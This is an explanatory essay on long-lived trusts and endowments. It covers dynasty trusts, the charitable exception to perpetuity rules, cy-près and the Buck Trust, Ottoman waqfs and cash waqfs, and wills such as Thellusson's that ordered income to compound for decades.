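A fund can keep compounding even as the number of descendants grows. Under these assumptions, that number rises by about 2.8% a year, so the amount per person increases if the fund grows faster than that. A trustee earning 5% could pay out roughly 2.2% a year and keep the amount per person steady, while the fund grew sixteenfold every century. With three children per descendant, the fund would have to grow by about 4.5% a year to keep the amount per person steady.

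The greater danger to a compounding fund is litigation, because each generation has more descendants who might sue a trustee for refusing to pay them. After 200 years, the 256 youngest beneficiaries are almost strangers to the founder, and may prefer money now to a larger fund for people born in another century.

### Are dynasty trusts a good idea?

The simplest argument for perpetual trusts is that they save tax and creating one is voluntary. A long trust can also protect a family from its own members' mistakes. Many include a "spendthrift" clause, which stops beneficiaries from selling their future payments and creditors from seizing them. A beneficiary who gambles away one payment will still receive the next. Kades, in *Anti Trusts*, objects that the clause also stops people whom the beneficiary has injured from collecting compensation from the trust, and argues that private trusts in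 their present flexible form do more harm than good.

The legal scholar Jonathan Macey has argued that settlors take the danger of unforeseen changes into account when they write a trust's terms. They can do this by including a broad discretion or a power of appointment, but only by leaving decisions to people they will never meet.

Waggoner doubts that either settlors or legislators have thought so far ahead, and blames Congress most. He argues that by granting an exemption without a time limit, Congress created an artificial incentive for trusts that few people had wanted. The evidence from before 1986 supports this. Dukeminier and Krier are more charitable, suggesting that the old rule may already have outlived its usefulness but was too obscure for anyone to campaign against until the tax gave banks and their clients a reason to.

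Kades fears that perpetual trusts will create a hereditary elite. He predicts that founders will design them to raise their family's status. Such a trust would fund only the descendants most likely to win wealth, office or fame, and would press those who succeed to add their own fortunes. This would largely avoid the dilution that Waggoner projects, because most descendants would receive little or nothing. Kades would limit each family to one such trust and tax it more heavily as it aged.

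Kades's prediction is a thought experiment. It assumes that people have an evolved drive to found dynasties, which is hard to reconcile with how few settlors used perpetual trusts in the three states that allowed them before 1986. Kades could answer that habits formed over three centuries of the perpetuity rule take time to change, and he accepts that nobody yet knows how settlors will use their new freedom. For evidence of political harm, he relies on the economist Wojciech Kopczuk's observation that countries with more concentrated wealth tend to be worse governed. Kades calls this evidence only suggestive. It also concerns concentrated wealth in general, which can persist without perpetual trusts.

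### Constitutional bans on perpetuities

Some state constitutions forbid perpetuities, and a legislature cannot override its state's constitution with an ordinary statute. Nevada's legislature passed a law allowing perpetual trusts on condition that voters lift the state's constitutional ban, but in November 2002 the voters refused. By late 2005 Nevada nevertheless allowed trusts to last 365 years.

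Whether such a law is valid depends on what "perpetuity" means in the constitution. In *Unconstitutional Perpetual Trusts*, a 2014 article that Cronan cites, the legal scholars Steven Horowitz and Robert Sitkoff call the contemporary perpetual trust "a modern fee tail", or entail. If the constitutional bans were aimed at entails, they should also cover a trust that does the same thing with shares and bonds. A defender of Nevada's law could reply that a 365-year trust is not perpetual because it has a fixed end date. But an entail did not have to last for ever to be objectionable, and 365 years is about fourteen generations.

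The argument could also apply to trusts in states without a ban. A family whose home state forbids perpetuities might set up a trust in South Dakota. If a dispute then came before the home state's courts, they would have to decide whether to respect the choice of South Dakota law. When Sitkoff and Schanzenbach wrote in 2005, no appellate court had definitively settled whether settlors could avoid their home state's perpetuity rule by choosing another state's law.

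## Why may charitable funds last for ever, and who can change their purpose?

Courts had long allowed people to dedicate property to charity for ever, so charitable trusts did not need the reforms that made family trusts perpetual. Courts were less willing to let a charity save its income for ever, and they kept the power to redirect the money if its original purpose failed.

### The charitable exception

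In 1855 William Russell of St Louis gave land in Arkansas to fund a school named after him. He died the next year without founding it. His heirs sued for the property in 1878, arguing among other things that he had created a perpetuity. The US Supreme Court ruled against them in *Russell v. Allen* (1883). Justice Horace Gray wrote that charities may be perpetual because they serve "objects of permanent interest and benefit to the public". For the same reason, a charity must benefit an indefinite group of people. A trust for ten named orphans is a private trust, even if the settlor set it up out of kindness.

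Courts still apply the exception for charities when heirs challenge a trust. An Arkansas couple died in 1989 and left a charitable trust with no end date. Some of their heirs persuaded a federal court that the trust broke the rule against perpetuities, but an appeals court reversed the decision and reinstated the trust, according to Church Law & Tax's *Charitable Trusts and the Rule Against Perpetuities* (1993).

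The Canadian article *Charities and the rule against perpetuities* (2008) explains that the rule does apply to charities, although lawyers often say it does not. A gift that will reach a charity only if some future event happens must generally still vest within the rule's time limit. The main exceptions are that property may pass from one charity to another at any future time, and that a trust for a charitable purpose may last for ever.

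Judges evidently want charitable trusts to be perpetual. A private beneficiary with an unrestricted right to all of a fund's income can often end the trust and take the capital, but courts do not let a charity in the same position do so. The lack of a beneficiary in whom the property could vest does not fully explain the unlimited duration, because non-charitable purpose trusts also lack one and the law limits how long they can last.

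The usual justification is public benefit, which the Canadian article finds incomplete. Saying that charities may last for ever because they do good is close to saying that they may do so because they are charities. A fuller argument would have to show that people give more when their gifts can be permanent, and that the extra good outweighs what is lost by tying up the capital. The article found no statistics on the first point in the Canadian literature. It objects to the second because every generation gives up the use of the whole fund but benefits only from the income. The capital still finances businesses, but the public loses the charitable work that the money could have paid for.

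### Lasting for ever and accumulating for ever

A charity that spends all its income can last for ever without growing if its investments keep up with inflation. For its wealth to compound, it has to save some of that income, and the law is much stricter about saving than about lasting for ever.

Under the 2009 Act, an English charity can outlast any new private trust, but it can generally accumulate income for only 21 years. According to the Ministry of Justice, this period starts on the first day the trustees must or may accumulate the income. A settlor can instead allow accumulation until the settlor dies. The limit does not apply where a court or the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, has provided for the accumulation.

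Like the earlier limit on private trusts, this one does not apply to capital gains. Suppose a charity earns 5% a year after inflation, 2% from dividends and 3% from rising share prices. If it saves everything for 21 years and then spends only its dividends, its fund will grow about 550-fold in two centuries. Without the limit, the fund could grow about 17,000-fold. The rule removes about 97% of the final sum, but $1 million would still become about $550 million.

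American courts ask whether an accumulation is reasonable rather than limiting it to a fixed number of years. They had upheld modest ones, as the Second Circuit Court of Appeals did in *Duggan et al. v. Slocum* (1899), where a will let trustees save the income for ten years or more before spending it. Frank James, who died in 1960, planned a far longer one. He left about $52,500, including money due later from another part of his estate, in trust for a group of Masonic homes in Pennsylvania. Every 20 years the trustee was to pay the homes half the income and add the other half to the capital. After 220 years the homes' share would rise to three-quarters, and after 400 years they would receive the whole fund.

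The projected final sum depended almost entirely on the rate of return. One judge's figures were $16 million at 3%, $150 million at 4%, $1.6 billion at 5% and $19 billion at 6%.

The Masonic lodge that ran the homes asked for the income every year instead. A Pennsylvania statute seemed to prevent this, because it exempted charities from its limits on accumulation. The lower court read the exemption literally and upheld the will, but the state's Supreme Court reversed. Roberts (1964), in *James Estate*, reasoned that legislators could not have meant to permit absurd results, and quoted a lower-court judge's example of $10,000 left to accumulate for 10,000 years. A charity that saved all its income for ever would never help anyone. The saving must therefore stop at some point, and since the legislature had not decided when, the courts had to.

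James had given no reason for waiting 400 years, such as a new building or any other need too large to meet from current income. The court held the accumulation void and ordered the trustee to pay out the income as it arose, though the trust itself could continue for its full 400 years. The court distinguished Benjamin Franklin's 200-year funds, which had been lending money to young tradesmen all along.

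An accumulation must be reasonable given the trust's "purposes, facts and circumstances". In *Trust of Holdeen* (Roberts, 1979), the same court quoted this wording from an American legal restatement when it rejected accumulations of 500 and 1,000 years. A settlor who states a plausible purpose can therefore probably save for longer than one who states none. A court applies the test only if somebody brings a case, and the oldest of the Holdeen trusts had existed for 34 years by then.

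### How cy-près works

A perpetual charity is likely to outlive the problem its founder had in mind. Cy-près, from the Norman French for "as near as possible", is the court's power to give the charity a new purpose. *The Buck Trust* (Dale, 1987) describes the traditional American version, which a court applies in three steps.

1. The court decides whether the original purpose has failed. It must have become impossible, impracticable or illegal to carry out. The existence of a better use for the money is not enough.
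2. The court looks for a general charitable intention, meaning a sign that the settlor wanted to support charity more broadly and not just this one project. If there is none, the trust fails and the property normally goes back to the settlor's estate.
3. The court chooses a new purpose within that general intention and as close as it can get to the original one.

The trustees and the attorney general may propose a new purpose for the fund. The court judges the proposal by the settlor's intention, not by what the trustees, the attorney general or the public would prefer.

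The new purpose has to stay close to the old one, as a Massachusetts case shows. Francis Jackson of Boston, who died in 1861, left one fund to create "a public sentiment that will put an end to negro slavery" and another to help fugitive slaves. Slavery was illegal throughout the country by the time the court ruled in *Edmund Jackson vs. Wendell Phillips & others* in 1867, but the court held that it could carry out the gifts as closely as possible to what Jackson had intended. Each fund kept its general aim and served much the same people as before. The first went to educate freed people in the South, and the second to poor black people in and around Boston, with preference for those who had escaped from slavery.

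Legislators have since widened the power. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most American states have adopted, also lets a court change a purpose that has become wasteful, and no longer requires the court to find that the donor had a general charitable intention. Since 1960, English courts have been able to change the original purpose when it has ceased to be a suitable and effective use of the property, judged by the spirit of the gift.

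Cy-près weakens a founder's control but helps the fund survive. If a charity with a fixed mandate achieves its purpose, for example because someone cures the disease it was set up to fight, a court can redirect its money to another disease. A private trust, by contrast, ends when its purpose is achieved and the trustee hands over the money.

### The Buck Trust

The Buck Trust was a test of whether a fund can become too large for its purpose. Beryl Buck, a widow in Marin County, just north of San Francisco, died on 30 May 1975. She left most of her estate to care for the needy in Marin and for other charitable, religious or educational purposes "in that county". The San Francisco Foundation, which made grants in Marin and four neighbouring counties, was to decide how to distribute the money.

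Most of the fund was stock in Belridge Oil, a company with large reserves in southern California. *The San Francisco Foundation* (Augsburger, Chang and Meehan, 1998) puts the bequest at $7.6 million when Buck died, while the shares were valued at about $11.7 million for the estate's tax deduction. In 1979 Shell bought Belridge for $3,665 a share, which made the trust's holding worth $253 million. By early 1987 the trust had about $450 million.

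Marin was then the second-wealthiest county in the United States. The San Francisco Foundation's *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust* reports that the foundation was giving far more there each year than in its other four counties combined. In January 1984 the foundation asked a court to let it spend part of the trust's income in those other counties after a three-year transition.

Buck's will clearly showed a general charitable intention. It said that if her stated purposes became impossible, a court should give the money to other charities. Nobody seriously argued that spending the money in Marin was illegal or impossible, so the case depended on the word "impracticable". The foundation argued that the size of the trust, the wealth of Marin and the greater need elsewhere made the restriction impracticable, inexpedient and inefficient. It did not argue that Marin had run out of charitable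 needs. Its director had written a year earlier that worthwhile applications exceeded the available income and would probably do so for at least five more years.

The foundation's strongest argument came from John Simon, a Yale professor it had consulted. He observed that large foundations usually serve large areas, and argued that Buck thought her gift fitted this pattern and might well have chosen to share an unexpected fortune with Marin's neighbours. But the judge believed her lawyer, John Elliott Cook, who said that Buck had expected the shares to become much more valuable and would have wanted the money to stay in Marin whatever the amount.

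The trial began in February 1986. The judge soon excluded evidence about needs in other counties, since greater need elsewhere could not show that Buck's purpose had failed. The foundation could still try to show that its grants in Marin were inefficient, but this required its staff to criticise charities they had previously praised. These charities then campaigned to have the foundation removed as trustee. In July the foundation withdrew its request and resigned. Some of its supporters continued the case without it, and on 15 August the judge ruled that cy-près did not apply. The lawyers received more than $12 million from the trust.

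Nobody appealed, so the ruling did not bind other courts, and a court today might be able to consider whether the restriction was wasteful. But the case suggests that growth is not in itself a reason to change a charity's purpose, even when the charity has grown more than 30-fold and serves one of the richest places in the country. If the foundation had won, the money would still have belonged to a perpetual charity.

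The foundation had first considered changing the purpose without going to court. Like most community foundations, which pool gifts from many donors to serve one area, it had a "variance power" to alter the terms of gifts. Using it required a unanimous vote of the distribution committee, which voted four to two, with one abstention. Cook testified that he had not known about this power and would have advised Buck to choose another trustee if he had. A founder who wants the original purpose to last therefore needs to check the trustee's rules as well as the terms of the trust.

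### Changing the means instead of the purpose

Cy-près changes what a charity is for. Under a doctrine called deviation, a court can also change a trust's administrative terms, which tell the trustees how to pursue its purpose. Suppose a will tells trustees to support a hospital and invest only in railway bonds. If the railways go bankrupt, a court can let the trustees buy other investments, and the money will still support the hospital. In general the trustees must show that, because of circumstances the settlor did not foresee, following the instruction would defeat or seriously impair the trust's purpose. They do not have to show that the purpose has failed, or that the settlor had a general charitable intention.

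The distinction between purpose and administrative terms matters for a fund that is supposed to compound. The Masonic lodge in the James case described its request as a change to administrative terms, under which the same homes would receive the money for the same purpose, only sooner. The court agreed that the accumulation was "merely incidental" to James's main aim of supporting the homes. A court is likely to treat growth as a means of helping someone, even if the founder saw centuries of growth as the whole point of the fund, and to change the terms if they delay that help without good reason.

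### What makes endowments spend?

Litigation is slow and uncertain. The US Congress has set a minimum rate of spending for private foundations, which are grant-making charities that usually depend on one family or company for their money.

Each year a private foundation must distribute about 5% of the average value of its investments. It has until the end of the following year. Reasonable costs of running its charitable programmes count towards the total. If it falls short, it owes a tax of 30% of the shortfall, and a further 100% if it still does not distribute the money. Congress introduced a minimum in 1969, partly because donors were taking tax deductions immediately while charities waited years for the money. A foundation must follow the rule even if its founder told it to accumulate.

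A foundation that earns 5% a year after inflation and pays out 5% keeps the same purchasing power for ever. One that earns 7% can still grow by 2% a year, or about 52-fold in two centuries. The rule therefore slows compounding without preventing it. It does not apply to public charities, which include schools, universities and community foundations, so the Hershey trust could lawfully spend far less than 5%.

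Universities and most other charities with endowments come under the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act of 2006, which every state except Pennsylvania has adopted in some form. It lets a charity spend or save as much of an endowment as is prudent, after considering factors such as inflation, expected returns, the charity's other resources and the preservation of the fund. The Act sets no minimum level of spending. Some states have added an optional clause that presumes spending above 7% of a fund's average value to be imprudent, so in those states the law discourages high spending more than low spending. The Act also makes it easier to change the purpose of small, old funds. Under the model text, if a fund is more than 20 years old and worth less than $25,000, the charity can change an outdated restriction 60 days after notifying the attorney general.

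Congress has put more pressure on the richest private universities through tax. In 2017 it imposed a 1.4% tax on the net investment income of those with at least 500 students and $500,000 of assets per student. In 2025 it replaced the single rate with three, starting with tax years that begin in 2026, and exempted institutions with fewer than 3,000 tuition-paying students.

| Endowment per student | Tax on net investment income |
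|---|---:|
| $500,000 to $750,000 | 1.4% |
| Above $750,000, up to $2 million | 4% |
| Above $2 million | 8% |

A university owes this tax whether it spends its income or saves it, so the tax slows growth without directly requiring any spending. If an endowment's taxable income is 7% of its value each year, the top rate would reduce its annual growth by 0.56 percentage points. An endowment that would otherwise grow by 2% a year after spending and inflation would then grow about 17-fold in two centuries instead of 52-fold.

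### How fast have old endowments grown?

Some Oxford and Cambridge colleges have held land for more than 500 years, and their archives let researchers measure returns over unusually long periods. *The Rate of Return on Real Estate* (Chambers, Spaenjers and Steiner, 2021) uses the records of individual properties that four of these colleges owned between 1901 and 1983. After costs and inflation, the total return was about 2.3% a year on residential property and 4.5% on farmland. These returns came almost entirely from rent, and rents barely grew faster than prices over the long run. A college that spent its rents therefore kept its wealth but barely increased it after inflation.

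American endowments hold more shares and spend more. The *2024 NACUBO-Commonfund Study of Endowments*, an annual survey of more than 650 institutions, reported an average return of 6.8% a year over the ten years to June 2024, and an average spending rate of 4.8% in the final year. Consumer prices rose by about 2.8% a year over the decade. At those rates, an endowment without new gifts would lose almost 1% of its purchasing power a year. Part of university endowments' growth therefore comes from gifts, which a dead founder's fund cannot count on.

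The Buck Trust's later history is similar. The Marin Community Foundation, which took over the trust in 1987, reports in *Our History* that the trust has since distributed more than $1 billion and is still worth more than $1 billion. But consumer prices have nearly tripled since 1987, so the original $450 million has grown little in real terms, if at all.

None of these funds was trying to grow as fast as possible, so the returns before spending are a better guide to what a compounding fund could earn. Even those are probably too optimistic, because a study of surviving institutions leaves out the ones that failed. Durham College and Canterbury College, two Oxford colleges for monks, closed in the 1540s after Henry VIII dissolved the monasteries. By 1901, when the property study begins, any college with medieval endowments had already survived the Reformation and a civil war.

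The effect can be large even when failures are rare. Suppose many funds each earn 4% a year after inflation and spend nothing, and 1% of the remaining funds lose everything each year. After 200 years, about 87 of every 100 funds will have failed, and each survivor will have grown about 2,550-fold. The average across all the original funds, counting the failures as zero, will be about 340-fold.

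## How did the waqf hold property for centuries?

Rulers in the medieval Middle East often seized private fortunes when they were short of money, so landowners faced the same kind of danger as Oxford's monastic colleges. Many protected their property by turning it into a waqf, an Islamic endowment that its founder permanently dedicates to a purpose. A ruler who seized a waqf risked looking impious. Kuran (2001), in *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law*, dates the legal form to the years after about 755. Waqfs paid for most of the region's medieval mosques and practically all its soup kitchens, and some kept their property for centuries before modern governments took control.

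### The deed, the manager and the judge

The Qur'an does not mention the waqf. Jurists justified it mainly with hadiths, which are reports of what Muhammad and his companions said and did. *Waqf, Its Substitution (Istibdāl), and Selected Resolutions of Islāmic Fiqh Academy India*, by al-Fijawi, Aung and Gamon, includes the key one. Umar, later the second caliph, asks Muhammad what to do with some excellent land. Muhammad suggests that he hold back the land and give away what it yields. Umar does so, on condition that nobody may sell the land, give it away or inherit it. Kuran doubts the authenticity of many such reports because the written versions date from long after Muhammad's death.

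The founder of a waqf had to own the property and, with some exceptions, be a Muslim. The founder declared that the property would serve a stated purpose for ever, usually in a written deed, and registered the deed with the Islamic court. The deed named the first manager, or mutawalli, and usually gave a rule for choosing later ones. The manager collected rents, hired staff and spent the money as the deed directed. A local judge settled disputes and supervised the manager, but the supervision was close only for charitable waqfs. The waqf was not a legal person, so the manager went to court as an individual.

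In 1552 Hurrem, the wife of the Ottoman sultan Suleyman the Magnificent, founded a waqf in Jerusalem. She gave it 26 villages, 11 flour mills, two soap plants, two bathhouses, several shops and a covered bazaar. For centuries their revenue supported a mosque, two hostels and a huge soup kitchen.

The schools of Islamic law disagreed about who owned waqf property. Most jurists held that ownership passed to God, so nobody could sell the property. Under the Maliki school, the founder remained the owner but could not dispose of the property, and could limit the waqf to a fixed term. Abu Hanifa, who founded the Hanafi school, thought a founder could take the property back unless a judge had ruled the waqf binding or the waqf was to begin at the founder's death.

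The Ottomans followed the Hanafi school, so founders used a staged lawsuit to get round Abu Hanifa's objection. *Ottoman Cash Waqfs Revisited* (Cizakca, 2010) describes one from the city of Bursa in 1676. Mehmed Ali gave a manager 50 grus, a modest sum, to lend out, with the return paying for an annual banquet for the poor. He then demanded the money back. The manager refused, and the judge ruled that the waqf was irrevocable, as both men had intended. English landowners had used sham lawsuits for the opposite purpose, to free land from entails.

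### Charity, family and confiscation

A charitable waqf served a public purpose, such as a mosque, a hospital or the poor, while a family waqf mainly served the founder's relatives and descendants. According to Hoexter's *The Idea of Charity*, these terms were only descriptive until the twentieth century, and the same law governed both kinds. Jurists accepted that supporting one's family was a pious act. But because a family can die out, every deed needed a permanent final beneficiary, such as the poor.

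Most waqfs served both charity and the founder's family. Kuran cites a study of eighteenth-century Ottoman waqfs in which 18% were strictly charitable and 7% helped nobody outside the family. The other 75% favoured the family but also spent significant sums on outsiders. A founder could serve as the first manager, draw a salary and hire relatives. Managers of family waqfs usually received 10% to 15% of the income.

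A waqf also let its founder avoid the Islamic law of inheritance, which reserves two-thirds of an estate for relatives, largely in fixed shares. These rules break up fortunes over time. If each share passes to four equal heirs every 25 years, an estate is in 256 pieces after a century. By dedicating property during life, a founder could keep it whole and choose who would benefit. Founders chose very differently. Between 1800 and 1860, 98% of family waqfs in Tripoli, in present-day Lebanon, included daughters, but only 12% of those in Nablus, in Palestine, did.

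Kuran thinks protection from confiscation was probably the main motive for most waqf founders outside the sultans' households. Sultans could not borrow enough from their subjects in an emergency, because nobody trusted them to repay, so they seized property instead. Waqfs were safer, though not immune. In the two and a half centuries before the Ottomans conquered Egypt in 1517, six rulers of Egypt tried to seize major waqfs, and judges largely stopped them. In the 1470s Sultan Mehmed II took hundreds of villages from waqfs, but his son gave them back.

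The pattern of founding fits this explanation. Members of the ruling class, whose fortunes depended on the sultan's favour, founded 80% to 90% of waqfs in eighteenth-century Turkey. In seventeenth-century Bursa, where confiscation was rare, few new waqfs were for families. The eighteenth-century figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ruling class also had the most property to give. Some of its members had taken that property from the state and used a waqf to make their title look respectable.

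A waqf was relatively safe partly because it spent its income on something local people valued, which matters for a fund meant to compound. People expected the rich to pay for public services, and a rich man who founded no waqf gave the sultan a widely accepted excuse to take his wealth.

### Exchanging assets and leasing them out

Owning a particular building forever is a poor way to keep wealth. Fires and earthquakes destroyed waqf property, farmland lost its fertility and towns grew in new directions. The main remedy was istibdal, in which the manager sells an asset or swaps it for another, and the replacement is covered by the same deed.

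The four Sunni schools of law differ on whether waqf property may be exchanged. According to *The Waqf Replacement* (Abu Khashreef, 2014), most Maliki and Shafi'i jurists forbid it, while the Hanbali school allows it on some conditions and the Hanafi school allows it most freely. A founder could authorise exchanges in the deed, but if the deed did not mention them, even Hanafi law required the manager to get a judge's approval and, from about 1544, the sultan's permission as well, as IslamicMarkets' *The Ten Conditions of Waqf* explains. Kuran adds that without the founder's authority, the manager could normally sell a property only if it had stopped producing any revenue, not just because its return was low.

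In 1947 many Muslims left northern India for Pakistan and abandoned mosques, schools and cemeteries. Fifty years later the Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of Indian jurists, asked scholars what could be done with the waqf property there (they treated mosques as a separate problem). Al-Fijawi and colleagues report that most would let it be sold or exchanged if the proceeds went to a new waqf with the same purpose where Muslims still lived. Most refused to let the money go to Muslim education or welfare in general, because the founders had not chosen those purposes.

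Exchange therefore changed a waqf's assets but not its purpose. If the purpose failed, the income went to the poor, a less tailored remedy than cy-près. Kuran imagines an inn for merchants that stands empty after the trade routes move. Unless the founder had allowed it, the manager could not use the endowment to run a port, or even another inn. Eventually the money would go to a soup kitchen or a shelter.

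Managers could also raise money from leases. Classical law limited these to one year, or three for land, so tenants had little reason to maintain a property. After fires destroyed much waqf property in Istanbul, an Ottoman law of 1611–12 recognised a "double rent". The tenant paid a lump sum roughly equal to the property's value, which the manager used for rebuilding, and then a small annual rent. In return the tenant could stay for up to 90 years. Over time tenants gained the right to sell the lease or leave it to their children, and some families came to treat the property as their own. Most of the waqf's wealth passed to the tenants, although the waqf itself continued to exist in law.

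Exchanges were open to abuse too. A manager could trade a good farm for his uncle's poor one and bribe the judge to approve the exchange. Shortly before the Ottoman conquest, a judge in Cairo ruled that the land under al-Azhar, the city's mosque and college, could be sold to someone who wanted to build a mansion.

### The cash waqf

Classical jurists generally insisted that a waqf hold land or buildings because money is easy to lose. But some Hanafi jurists accepted gifts of movable property, and founders began to endow cash. The manager lent the cash out, usually for a year, and spent the return on the waqf's purpose. By the sixteenth century, more than half of new Ottoman waqfs were cash waqfs.

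The loans seemed to break the Islamic ban on interest, so lenders relied on legal devices that the courts accepted. In the most common one, borrowers transferred a house to the waqf as security, went on living there and paid "rent" until they repaid the loan. Some modern jurists argue that the waqfs were taking a share of the borrower's profits, which Islamic law permits. Cizakca tested this on the accounts of 1,563 cash waqfs in Bursa between 1667 and 1805. A share of profits would rise and fall with business, but all except four of the waqfs earned a steady 9% to 12%, so in economic terms they were charging interest.

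Opponents also objected that money would not last for ever. To test this, Cizakca sampled volumes of Bursa's registers about 20 years apart, from 1555 to 1823, and identified 761 separate funds. At least 148 of them, or 19%, lasted more than a century. That is equivalent to losing about 1.6% of the surviving funds every year, and at that rate fewer than 4% would last two centuries.

The true survival rate was probably higher, because clerks often left out the name of a fund's district, which made the fund impossible to trace, and the registers end before any fund that began after 1723 could reach its hundredth year. Nobody has calculated a comparable rate for waqfs of land and buildings, so the old argument about which kind lasted longer remains unsettled.

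Some cash waqfs did accumulate wealth. One fund, which helped the residents of a Bursa district pay their taxes, lent 2,729 grus to 20 people in 1785 and earned 257.5 grus. It spent only 86.5 grus and added the other 171 to its capital, a gain of 6.3% in one year. If it had kept up that rate for a century, its capital would have grown more than 400-fold.

There is no sign that any fund did so. Cizakca examined 36 of the 148 long-lived funds and found that 29 had increased their capital, by saving income or by receiving money from other waqfs. Cizakca concludes that this growth helped them survive. But the sample contains no funds that failed, and a fund that lasts longer has more time to add capital, so survival may explain the growth. Cizakca also does not report how much the capital grew or whether it kept up with prices. Altay and Bulut (2024) found that the capital of cash waqfs in southeast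 Europe tended to fall between the sixteenth and early twentieth centuries, even as the number of waqfs rose.

Founders also limited growth by fixing the rate at which their money could be lent. In the late seventeenth century the Bursa funds earned less than 11%, while French merchants in Istanbul reported market rates of 18% to 25%. Cizakca and Kuran both argue that managers exploited this gap by borrowing from their own waqfs and lending the money on at a higher rate. Managers did borrow from their funds. In 1785 Ahmet Efendi, who ran six funds, owed 79 grus to four of them. But the registers name borrowers only from 1749, when lending to Istanbul may have brought little profit. The last Istanbul rate that Cizakca gives, 10% in 1748, is below what the Bursa funds charged a year later.

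### Did rigid deeds trap resources?

Kuran argues that the waqf helped make the Middle East poorer than western Europe. His argument starts from what he calls "static perpetuity", the rule that a manager must follow the founder's instructions exactly and may not infer powers that the deed does not give. If a founder wrote that a farm was to grow cabbages, the manager could not plant an apple orchard. Many Ottoman deeds included a standard list of permitted changes, but the manager could normally use it only once.

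Such rules made sense to founders who feared dishonest managers and lived in an economy that hardly changed. They became a hindrance when technology and trade began to change quickly. In 1789, some of the staff of Hurrem's waqf wanted to hire a money changer to cope with its growing finances. The manager refused because the waqf's deed, then 237 years old, did not provide for the post.

The waqf's lack of legal personality made matters worse. European towns, universities and religious orders became corporations, which could own property, change their own rules and pool their members' money. A waqf could do none of these things unless its founder had provided for them. Small waqfs that each maintained a stretch of road or a water pipe could not merge to do the work more cheaply. Kuran suggests that waqfs with corporate powers might have grown into city governments strong enough to resist the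 sultan, which would have made property safer for everyone.

The argument depends on waqfs having held a great deal of property. Kuran collects these estimates:

| Place | Date | Share of farmland held by waqfs |
|---|---|---:|
| Algeria | Mid-nineteenth century | One-half |
| Tunisia | 1883 | One-third |
| Turkey | 1923 | Three-quarters |
| Egypt | About 1923 | One-eighth |
| Iran | About 1923 | One-seventh |

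One historian estimated that the Ottoman Empire's roughly 20,000 waqfs had a combined income equal to a third of the state's revenue at the end of the eighteenth century. Kuran infers that they controlled about a third of the productive land. The Turkish figure is hard to reconcile with this estimate because it is more than twice as high, even though it follows a century in which the state had been taking control of waqfs. Kuran accepts that the estimates rest on debatable assumptions but considers their general size reliable.

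Other historians had already found waqfs more adaptable than the legal rules suggest. In sixteenth-century Trabzon, on the Black Sea, courts let managers make repairs, adjust payments to market conditions and offer long, cheap leases to tenants who would improve a property. In the seventeenth century, a Palestinian jurist was asked whether the endowment of a rich mosque whose congregation had moved away could go to another mosque. He answered that the law was open to interpretation.

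Hoexter's research on Algiers provides the best evidence that waqfs could be flexible. The city's largest foundation, for the poor of Mecca and Medina, was the final beneficiary of many family waqfs and collected their property as the families died out. In about 200 years it went from almost nothing to running nearly 1,750 properties, including some that it managed for mosques and for the local poor, according to Hoexter's book *Endowments, rulers, and community*. Its managers also enlarged the endowment through shrewd sales and exchanges. By the last decades of Ottoman rule they were exchanging property in good condition and granting perpetual leases on it, as *Adaptation to changing circumstances* describes. However, much of the foundation's growth over the two centuries came from absorbing other people's endowments rather than from compounding.

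Kuran answers that managers could make changes, but that doing so was difficult. They had to find authority in the deed or persuade a judge, and they might face a lawsuit from relatives whom the founder had cut out. Many managers must have decided not to try, and court records don't show changes that nobody attempted. Those who evaded the rules encouraged a wider habit of breaking the law. These points support the claim that rigid deeds made change slower and harder. They are much weaker evidence that waqfs held back a whole region for centuries, because nobody has measured the economic harm, and missing records cannot establish how large it was.

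Flexibility also let managers abandon the founder's aims. Hurrem's deed described the beneficiaries so loosely that almost any Muslim in Jerusalem could qualify as either needy or devout. By the eighteenth century, the beneficiaries included some of the city's richest families and an Ottoman governor. Officials in Istanbul repeatedly cut the list, but the managers kept adding well-connected people. A more precise deed could be too rigid, for example by preventing the waqf from hiring a money changer.

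### State takeover and revival

Religious respect protected waqfs only as long as people thought waqfs deserved it. In 1630 a palace adviser, Koçi Bey, urged the sultan to take over most of them, arguing that they preserved family fortunes and did little for charity. Later sultans gradually followed this advice. By the nineteenth century corruption had damaged the waqfs' reputation, governments needed money, and reformers wanted to weaken the clerics whom waqfs supported.

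The Ottoman government placed the empire's waqfs under a central ministry. Cizakca attributes the change mainly to Sultan Mahmud II, while Kuran links it to the reforms of 1839. The founders' instructions no longer controlled how waqf revenue was spent, and the ministry used it for new palaces, imperial parades, streetcars and foreign debt. It called the money it returned to the waqfs "aid", and eventually cut this to a quarter of the original level. In 1863 it ordered managers of cash waqfs to send the Treasury any return that had no specific social use.

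Republican Turkey finished the process for the old cash waqfs in 1954, when it pooled their remaining capital to create a bank. In Algiers, French colonial officials fought beneficiaries over the income of local waqfs. Grangaud connects this struggle with the disappearance of many of the city's religious buildings. Egypt nationalised waqf land in 1812 but left waqf law in place, so founders created large new waqfs. In the 1860s Egypt directed the income of charitable waqfs into a common treasury, and in 1952 it abolished family waqfs.

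A 1967 Turkish law allowed people to found new cash waqfs. Modern Turkish waqfs, like those in Egypt, Morocco and Iran, are legal persons. Thousands of small donors can found one together, and it can hold cash and shares as well as land. Its board can sell a farm the founder gave, buy shares in a manufacturing company and help decide how best to serve the founder's purpose.

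## What happened to funds told to compound for centuries?

Most waqf founders wanted their managers to spend the income, but a few rich men in Britain and the United States wanted their trustees to save it for decades or centuries. Enough is known about four of their schemes to compare the expected results with the actual ones. None produced the expected fortune, for reasons ranging from money left idle to a target that kept rising.

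### Thellusson's will

Peter Thellusson, the London merchant whose will led Parliament to limit accumulation, left most of his fortune, about £600,000, to grow. His trustees were to use the income to buy more land until every son, grandson and great-grandson alive at his death in 1797 had died. The fund would then go to the eldest male descendants of his three sons. If there were none, it would help pay off the national debt.

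Forecasts of tens of millions of pounds alarmed Parliament at a time when the British government's entire revenue was roughly £20 million a year. At 5% a year, £600,000 would grow to £10.7 million in 59 years, when the last of these men actually died, and to £23 million in 75 years.

The Accumulations Act of 1800 left Thellusson's will in force. His family challenged the will and lost, in the Court of Chancery in 1799 and in the House of Lords in 1805. When the last person whose life set the trust's length died in 1856, his descendants went back to court over whether "eldest" meant the oldest man or the head of the senior branch. The Lords decided for the senior branch in 1859. The heirs received little more than Thellusson had left 62 years earlier.

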